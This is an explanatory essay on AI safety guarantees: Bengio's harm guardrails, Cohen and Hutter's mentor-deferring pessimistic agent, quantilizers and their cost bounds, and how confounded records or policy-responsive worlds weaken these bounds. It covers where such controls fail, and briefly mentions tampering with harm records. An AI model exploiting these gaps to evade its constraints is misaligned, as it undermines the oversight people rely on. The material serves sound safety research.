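The bound requires a variable for harm that each theory can predict. Developers don't have to define harm formally, but the data must contain information about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave the question of how to provide that information to future work. If people describe harm in ordinary language, different theories can contain different interpretations of it, and the guardrail uses the most alarming one that is still plausible.

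This offers some protection against harms that nobody listed. Suppose the van's instructions mention "damage", and oil in a stream counts as damage under one plausible theory. The guardrail will block a route that leaks oil, even if the oil doesn't count as damage under most of the theories. But if no theory in the set includes oil as a harm, the guardrail won't stop the van from leaking it. The slot machine experiment didn't test this protection, because harm had a single known definition.

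The records of harm may also be wrong. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the data cannot separate them. If someone tampers with the records, the evidence starts to favour the wrong theory. But with a small enough α, both theories are very likely to be in the set until the first failure. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

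### An agent that can ask a mentor

A guardrail that only blocks actions may leave the agent with nothing to do. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help, and cite Cohen and Hutter's earlier work. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a posterior over world models that each predict observations and rewards. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined posterior exceeds a fraction β, such as 0.95. It then plans to maximise its expected reward in the worst of those models. A larger β includes more models, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

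At each step, the agent either chooses the action itself or defers to the mentor. To decide, it draws a world model and a mentor model at random from its beliefs and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero. They don't assume that every mistake is reversible or that the world has finitely many states. The tradeoff is that they give no limit on how long this takes, and the agent can be computed only with very simple models.

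### Events that have never happened

Their main safety theorem covers any event E that has not happened before, such as the van entering the river. With high probability, the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might. This holds even if nobody has described E to the agent or thought of it.

The proof uses a twin of the true world model. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts a reward of zero forever. Since E has never happened, the two models have made identical predictions so far, and the ratio of their posteriors stays fixed. The true model's posterior is unlikely to collapse, for the reason Bengio and colleagues later used, so the twin's is unlikely to either. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else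 or asks the mentor.

Similar twins made learned imitators dangerous in the work by Cohen and colleagues described earlier. The pessimistic agent benefits from such twins because it takes into account the ones that predict disaster.

The probability that the agent never causes E first is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the twin's prior probability. If w is one in 100,000, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999995. The twin's prior tends to shrink as E becomes harder to describe. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, an event that takes 30 more bits needs a margin 1 − β about a billion times smaller. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action can raise w before the agent takes over. The theorem also requires a program to be able to recognise E within the computing limits of the world models, because otherwise the twin would not be among them.

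No single β below 1 covers every event. A very high β would also include twins for harmless events, such as the first delivery of a new year. If that date arrives whatever the agent does, every plan has a worst-case value of zero under the twin, so the agent has to ask the mentor. Once the delivery has gone well, the evidence rules out that twin.

### What depends on the mentor

The pessimistic agent uses both a set of world models and a trusted policy, and its guarantees depend on them in different ways.

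| Guarantee | What the world models must provide | What the mentor must provide |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't cause E first | The true model and its twin for E, with enough prior weight for the chosen β | Answers when the agent asks, but no particular standard of behaviour |
| E never happens | The same | Never causes E |
| The agent's expected reward eventually matches the mentor's | The true model, with some prior weight | A policy to which the agent gives some prior weight; its quality sets the standard |

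The guarantee in the first row would still hold with a reckless mentor, but the van might end up in the river on one of the mentor's turns. If the true world model had no prior weight, the guarantees would not hold even with an excellent mentor, because the agent might confidently choose a dangerous action without asking the mentor.

The mentor's behaviour constrains the agent differently from the way a base distribution γ constrains a quantilizer. Cohen and Hutter prove that, as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can recognise such actions within the same computing limits. They also show that the agent may take the mentor's actions at very different rates. In their example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much. For any value of β, the agent's long-run share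 of heads is above one half. If that share were 60%, a typical sequence of 1,000 choices would be more than 500 million times as likely under the agent as under the mentor. This probability ratio has no upper bound, so a quantilizer's limit on expected cost doesn't carry over to the agent.

A record with too many heads may be unprecedented. The theorem still holds, because the mentor's coin can produce that record on one of the mentor's turns. The agent can therefore drift away from ordinary behaviour by waiting for the mentor to set each precedent.

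The theorem protects against a harm that nobody specified only if that harm has never happened before. If no van has ever poisoned the town's water, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do so without the mentor, even if the reward ignores the water. But if the mentor's van already leaks a little oil on one route, the theorem doesn't protect against further leaks, because it covers only the first. The agent may then choose that route far more often than the mentor did if it yields more reward.

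## The same choice under both guarantees: what each one covers

A quantilizer would limit the expected harm from the oil leak, which the pessimistic agent's guarantee does not rule out. If people take the leaky route on one trip in fifty, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most one in five, so its expected harm from the oil is at most ten times theirs. This bound holds even if nobody knows how much oil the van loses or where the stream carries it. Both are facts about the world dynamics, so a bound over unknown costs appears to cover some of the uncertainty that a credal set is meant to handle.

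### One bound for every possible world

Let θ stand for one hypothesis about the world dynamics, and let c_θ(a) be the expected harm of action a if θ is true. Different hypotheses give different cost functions, but none of these functions is ever negative. Taylor's theorem therefore applies to each of them, and for every θ

Σ P(a) c_θ(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c_θ(a) = k_θ/q,

where P(a) is the quantilizer's probability of action a and k_θ is the base cost if θ is true. Not knowing the dynamics is therefore one more way of not knowing the cost function. The published work on quantilizers doesn't seem to state this as a theorem, although Kosoy came close with her remark that quantilization could help with traps.

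The quantilizer's bound doesn't require anyone to list the hypotheses, so it applies even if nobody has imagined the true θ. The bound is useful as long as k_θ is small in the true world. People already act in that world, so their habits and accident record reflect its dynamics, even where no engineer could describe them. Drivers who avoid a ford because a neighbour's van once got stuck there give it a low base probability without knowing anything about riverbeds. A credal-set agent is protected only against dynamics that its designers or a learning system have put into its set.

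The reduction also loses information. If engineers are certain that the river is the only danger on a route, a credal-set agent could use the bridge every time. In Taylor's worst-case problem, the opponent can still put all the harm on the bridge, so the quantilizer has to limit its use of the bridge as strictly as its use of the ford.

### What a wrong model still costs

A wrong model doesn't weaken the limit on harm, but it can rank actions wrongly and so lose the benefit of quantilizing. Suppose people choose the two arms of a slot machine equally often. One arm pays 0.3 on average and the other 0.7, but the model swaps the two averages. A 0.1-quantilizer then always chooses the arm that pays 0.3, while people average 0.5, so it adds risk and earns less than people do.

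The cap on the probability ratio does guarantee a minimum expected value. However bad the ranking is, the quantilizer can at worst put all its probability on the fraction q of γ's actions with the lowest true value, so its expected value is at least the average for that fraction. In the four-plan trading example, holding the present shares makes up the worst fifth of what the traders do, so a 0.2-quantilizer has an expected profit of at least 1, compared with 2.2 for the traders. With a small q, this guarantee may be of little use, since the worst 1% of human driving includes most of the crashes.

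### One choice, five variants

A single-choice version of the trap bandit from Aryal and colleagues is a convenient test case. Arm S gives an average reward of 0.3 and arm T gives 0.7. Neither arm has any other effect in a safe world, but in a risky world one pull of T in a hundred does damage of 1,000, which gives T an expected cost of 10. Suppose the world is risky, people choose T with probability 0.02, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks the arms by reward alone.

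T ranks first and makes up a fifth of the top tenth, so the quantilizer chooses it with probability 0.2. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, and its expected cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2. For people, the expected payoff is 0.308 and the expected cost is 0.2. The table compares the quantilizer with a maximin agent.

| Situation | Quantilizer's expected cost | Maximin agent takes | Maximin agent's expected cost |
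|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The agent's set includes the risky world, and its utility includes the damage | 2 | S | 0 |
| (b) The set leaves out the risky world | 2 | T | 10 |
| (c) The utility leaves out the damage | 2 | T | 10 |
| (d) As in (a), but people take T half the time | 10 | S | 0 |
| (e) As in (a), but the damage occurs only when a machine takes T | 2, though the human record suggests 0 | S | 0 |

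With the right set of worlds and utility function, the maximin agent calculates a worst case of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 for T and takes S. It instead calculates 0.7 if its designers considered only safe worlds, or if they included the risky world but wrote a utility function that counts only pay. Either mistake leads the agent to take T every time, at five times the quantilizer's cost. The quantilizer does equally well in all three situations because it doesn't use the set or the damage figure.

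Its cost of 2 is still too high, because it exceeds people's expected cost by 1.8 and brings only 0.072 more pay. Raising the largest ratio by 1 adds 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 to expected pay and k to the worst expected cost. A firm that knew its base cost should therefore imitate its people whenever k is above 0.008, and here k is 0.2. But the firm might well not know its base cost, because a record of 1,000 human choices has about an 82% chance of containing no accident.

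*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes choosing q as turning a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. In this example, as q falls from 1 to 0.02, the pay rises from 0.308 to 0.7 and the expected cost rises from 0.2 to 10. The cost rises gradually because halving q can at most double a quantilizer's expected cost. The maximin agent's knob is the size of its set. As in the full trap bandit, the agent switches from S to T once the highest probability of a risky world in its set falls below 0.04, and its expected cost then jumps from 0 to 10.

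### A low base cost

When people take T half the time, T alone more than fills the top tenth, so the quantilizer always takes it. The probability ratio is only 2, so the base cost of 5 rises to 10, while the theorem bounds the expected cost at 50. The guarantee holds but is useless, because ordinary behaviour was already dangerous.

This could happen wherever people regularly take a risk whose consequences they have not yet seen. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate their expected error. It also points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too. The cap on the ratio limits that danger only while people rarely build powerful maximisers. If engineers build automated optimisers every week, γ gives that action a substantial probability, and the cap offers little protection.

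### A cost that depends on the action alone

The machine-only trap breaks a different assumption. Taylor's cost function c(a) depends only on the action, which implies that an action does the same expected harm whoever takes it and however often. If only machines set off the trap, T has a cost of 0 in the human record, so the bound is ten times 0, or 0, while the quantilizer's real expected cost is 2.

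We can repair the theorem by letting the cost depend on the agent's policy P as well. The cap on the ratio then gives

Σ P(a) c(a, P) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a, P).

The right side still averages over what people would do, but in a world that responds to the machine. For this trap, a firm could estimate that average by having a machine imitate people. A machine that draws from γ has an expected cost of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, which gives the limit of 2.

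Imitation is a poor test if the world also responds to how often the machine takes T. Suppose rival firms set the trap only for someone they expect to take T more than one time in ten. The imitator takes T one time in fifty and never meets the trap, while the quantilizer takes it one time in five and does. Aryal and colleagues give everyday examples of worlds that respond to a policy, such as human drivers who anticipate how an autonomous vehicle drives and users who adapt to a recommendation system.

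The maximin agent in the last row of the table avoids the trap because its set describes what happens when the agent itself acts. An infra-Bayesian set can also contain worlds that respond to the policy, but someone has to think of including them. The designers of a quantilizer, however, don't need to foresee the danger of a ford if drivers already avoid it.

### When people know something the record leaves out

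Even if an action has the same effects whether a person or a machine takes it, people may be selective about when they take it. Suppose a warning light above the slot machine is on 98% of the time, and T has an expected cost of 10 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. People see the light and take T only when it is off. Their record shows T in 2% of choices and no harm, so the base cost appears to be 0.

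A quantilizer that cannot see the light takes T with probability 0.2 at any moment, so its expected cost is 0.2 × 0.98 × 10 = 1.96. If it instead imitated people's frequencies without seeing the light, its expected cost would be 0.02 × 0.98 × 10 = 0.196. This second figure is the base cost required by the theorem, but it is not in the record.

In general, let x be whatever the record leaves out, here the state of the light. Then

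(recorded cost) − (cost of sampling blindly) = Σ_a Cov[γ(a | x), c(a, x)],

where the covariance is over the possible values of x. If people avoid an action when it is dangerous, the covariance is negative and the record understates the blind cost. It can also be positive. Surgeons operate mostly on people who are already very ill, so their record may make an operation look more dangerous than it would be for a patient picked at random.

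Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example with drone recordings of motorway traffic. The drones record the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind can see. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, drivers always respond correctly to the light and earn a reward of 1. In the drone data, they seem to accelerate at random half the time. Every policy that uses only the drone data earns 0.5 in this example, including one that copies this pattern perfectly.

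The copy's probability ratio to the record is exactly 1, the safest value a quantilizer can have. If each wrong response costs 1, the drivers' expected cost is 0 and the copy's is 0.5, so no multiple of the recorded cost can bound the copy's cost.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, given a diagram of what influences what, copying is guaranteed to reproduce the expert's results if and only if some set of recorded variables accounts for every common influence on the choice and the reward. If the tail light affected the reward only through what drivers did, speed and position would be enough. The same condition removes the covariance from the quantilizer's base cost, provided γ is conditional on those variables.

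The simplest case is an agent that sees everything people see. Its "action" should then be a policy that covers both states of the light. People follow "take T only when the light is off" with probability 1 and "always take T" with probability 0, so the quantilizer can't choose the dangerous rule.

The record can mislead even when people don't know about x. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes hidden variables that the expert sees from those that the expert doesn't. In its airline example, experts set a profit margin without knowing the current operating costs, which also affect the ticket price and are missing from the dataset. If those costs push prices up mainly when a high price does little harm, the record understates the harm of charging that price at other times.

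An agent can sometimes work out the missing information from what has happened so far. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the history of a task to infer what the expert saw. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) proves that a learner that practises the task itself can eventually match the expert's average performance. The proof requires that the history reveal the hidden context and that early mistakes be reversible, so it does not cover environments with traps.

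A firm could also measure the blind cost by having a machine draw from γ without observing the light. If one in a hundred dangerous pulls causes an accident, the first accident would come after about 5,000 choices on average.

A credal set built from the same record has the same weakness. If the set is built around the observed accident frequency for T, which is zero, a long enough record makes it very narrow, and the maximin agent takes T every time. Asking a mentor who can see the light, like the one who guides the pessimistic agent, is safer here than calculating, because the mentor would take T only when the light is off.

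### The same set with the players exchanged

The quantilizer and the maximin agent also have a closer mathematical relation. The distributions Q that satisfy Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action form a closed, convex set around γ, so they meet the definition of a credal set. The two agents' problems are

- quantilizer: choose Q from this set to maximise the minimum over c of Σ Q(a) [U(a) − c(a)];
- maximin agent: choose any Q to maximise the minimum over θ in Θ of Σ Q(a) U_θ(a).

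Here c can be any non-negative function with a base cost of at most k, Θ is the maximin agent's set of possible worlds, and U_θ(a) is the expected utility of a in world θ. The quantilizer's credal set contains its permitted behaviour, and its opponent chooses the cost function c. The maximin agent's opponent instead chooses a world θ from Θ, and the utility function stays fixed.

Financial analysts already use the set of distributions that a quantilizer chooses from, but they let an opponent choose from it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the expected cost in the worst fraction α of cases. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) defines it equivalently as the highest expected cost under any distribution whose probability ratio to the original is at most 1/α. In the words of *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning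 and Planning* (2023), the probability of any outcome "can be increased by a factor of at most" 1/α. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the same formula for finitely many outcomes, except that its α is the share of cases left out of the average.

Suppose Borrow has a cost of 1, Dump has a cost of 7, and the other two trading plans have no cost. The worst fifth of the traders' behaviour consists of Dump, with probability 0.05, and Borrow, with probability 0.15. Its average cost is (0.05 × 7 + 0.15 × 1)/0.2 = 2.5. An opponent who may multiply any probability by up to 5 would raise Dump to 0.25 and Borrow to 0.75, which gives the same average cost.

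CVaR also gives a tighter bound than Taylor's if we know how costs are distributed under γ, even if we don't know which action has which cost. A q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most the CVaR of c at level q, which is never more than k/q. When people take T half the time, this bound is 10 instead of 50. The values 3.3 and 6.0 for a ratio of at most 10 in the earlier comparison of penalties are CVaRs of this kind.

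On the utility side, the quantilizer's expected utility is the average of the best fraction q, which is CVaR with the sign reversed. This explains the threshold that determined the best q for a given base cost. Chow and his co-authors define CVaR as the minimum over w of w plus the average excess of the cost above w, divided by α. If we put utility in place of cost and subtract k/q, the quantilizer's guaranteed value becomes the minimum over w of

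w + [(average excess of U above w under γ) − k]/q.

When w makes the average excess equal k, the bracket is zero for every q, so no quantilizer can guarantee more than this w.

### A budget for a sequence of moves

Chow and colleagues extend the idea to Markov decision processes. They let an opponent multiply each transition probability along a path by some factor, as long as the product of the factors never exceeds a budget η. The highest expected cost the opponent can cause is then exactly the CVaR of the total cost at level 1/η, so planning against bad luck also protects against a certain amount of error in the model. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases a training method on this connection.

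The budget prevents the opponent from choosing the worst case at every step. Doubling a probability ten times in a row would require a budget of 1,024, the same as the ratio for a trading desk that places ten bold orders in a row. Rectangular sets let the opponent start over at each step, which Chow and colleagues consider very conservative. Planning with a total budget is still tractable because the planner can include the remaining budget in the state.

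The same bookkeeping lets a quantilizer rank whole sequences while choosing one move at a time, at least when the moves have predictable results. Chow and his co-authors don't discuss quantilizers, but their equation also applies if the agent takes the opponent's place. Suppose a desk places an order on each of two mornings, people choose bold and cautious orders equally often, and q = 0.5. Drawing from the best half of the four sequences gives two bold orders with probability 0.5 and each mixed sequence with probability 0.25.

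To get this result one morning at a time, the agent first places a bold order with probability 0.75 (1.5 times the human rate) and a cautious order with probability 0.25 (0.5 times the human rate). It then multiplies q by the ratio for the order it placed. After a bold order, q becomes 0.75, and the agent places another bold order with probability 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. After a cautious order, q becomes 0.25, and its next order is always bold. The agent is never more than 2 times as likely as the human to produce a given sequence, whereas quantilizing each morning separately with q = 0.5 could make it 4 times as likely.

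### Combining the two protections

Since the two guarantees fail for different reasons, an obvious idea is to use both. Give each action the score m(a), its lowest expected utility in any world in the set Θ, and quantilize by that score. If the true world θ is in the set, U_θ(a) is at least m(a) for every action. The cap on the ratio also limits the expected harm that U leaves out. Together these give

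Σ Q(a) [U_θ(a) − c_θ(a)] ≥ Σ Q(a) m(a) − k_θ/q.

The proof of this combined guarantee uses only the two facts just stated, but the guarantee itself doesn't come from the published work. If the true world is missing from the set, the utility floor no longer holds, but expected harm is still at most k_θ/q. If the base cost is high, the floor still covers everything included in U.

In the two-arm example, the combined rule has an expected cost of 0 in the three situations where the maximin agent takes S. When the set omits the risky world or the utility omits the damage, the combined rule takes T with probability 0.2 and has an expected cost of 2, compared with 10 for the maximin agent. The rule fails if both protections fail together, as when people take T half the time and the set omits the risky world. In that case it always takes T.

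The cap can also prevent the agent from avoiding a dangerous action. Suppose people take T 95% of the time, and the agent's set and utility correctly represent T as dangerous. With q = 0.1, the agent can take S with probability at most 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so it has to take T the rest of the time, at an expected cost of 5. This is better than the human cost of 9.5, but a plain maximin agent would have no cost. With q = 0.05, the agent could take S every time, so the smaller q is safer here.

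Developers more often combine a trusted source with an objective by maximising a weighted sum. In 2019, Carey knew of no other published way to mix imitation and optimisation except quantilization, and warned that maximising a weighted sum can do unlimited harm when the reward is wrong. In the two-arm example, an agent could maximise its pay plus β log γ(a). It always takes S if β is above about 0.10. If β is below that, it always takes T, so its ratio for T is 50 and its expected cost is 10.

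### Why a joint choice can guarantee more

Scoring each action separately by its worst case ignores some of what the agent knows. Elga describes two opposite bets on a coin of uncertain bias. Suppose people take each bet a tenth of the time and otherwise refuse, and let q = 0.2. Each bet has a worst case of −2.5 and refusing has a worst case of 0, so the combined rule always refuses and guarantees 0.

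The cap would also allow the agent to take each bet with probability 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which guarantees 2.5, as before. The scores don't reflect this because one bet is scored as if the coin favours heads and the other as if it favours tails, though only one of these can be true. The same flaw made rectangular sets so pessimistic.

An agent can avoid it by choosing all its probabilities together, to

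maximise over Q the minimum over θ in Θ of Σ Q(a) U_θ(a), subject to Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every a.

The joint rule never guarantees less utility than the scoring rule, because the joint rule can also choose the scoring rule's distribution. The difference can be arbitrarily large. In a small game from *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025), each of two actions has a worst case of −M, while tossing a fair coin between them has a worst case of 0.

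Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, studied when a random decision beats every fixed one. When the probabilities are known, a fixed decision is best under fairly broad conditions. When the agent has only a set of possible distributions (a credal set), they prove that for every measure of risk averse to this uncertainty, there is some problem in which a random decision is strictly better than every fixed one. So an agent that faces a credal set may have a reason to randomise even if its utility function leaves nothing out.

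The joint rule can also choose how far to depart from γ. Let R be the largest ratio, in place of 1/q, and let k_θ be the highest base cost that the designers consider possible in world θ. For a set with finitely many corners, the agent solves a linear program for Q, R and the guaranteed value v. It makes v as large as possible, subject to

- v ≤ Σ Q(a) U_θ(a) − k_θ R for each corner θ;
- 0 ≤ Q(a) ≤ Rγ(a) for each action, with the probabilities adding up to 1.

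With the two bets and a base cost of 0.2 in every world, the solution is to toss a coin between the bets. This has a ratio of 5 and guarantees 2.5 − 5 × 0.2 = 1.5. Imitating people guarantees 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Always refusing guarantees −0.25, because refusing may also have a hidden cost. If the base cost is above 0.5, the solution is to imitate people.

Separate values of k_θ let designers specify, for instance, that ordinary trading does little hidden harm in a calm market and a great deal in a fragile one. But the harm limit then also depends on Θ. If the true market is more fragile than any in Θ, its base cost may be higher than every k_θ in the program, in which case the agent will have chosen too large a ratio.
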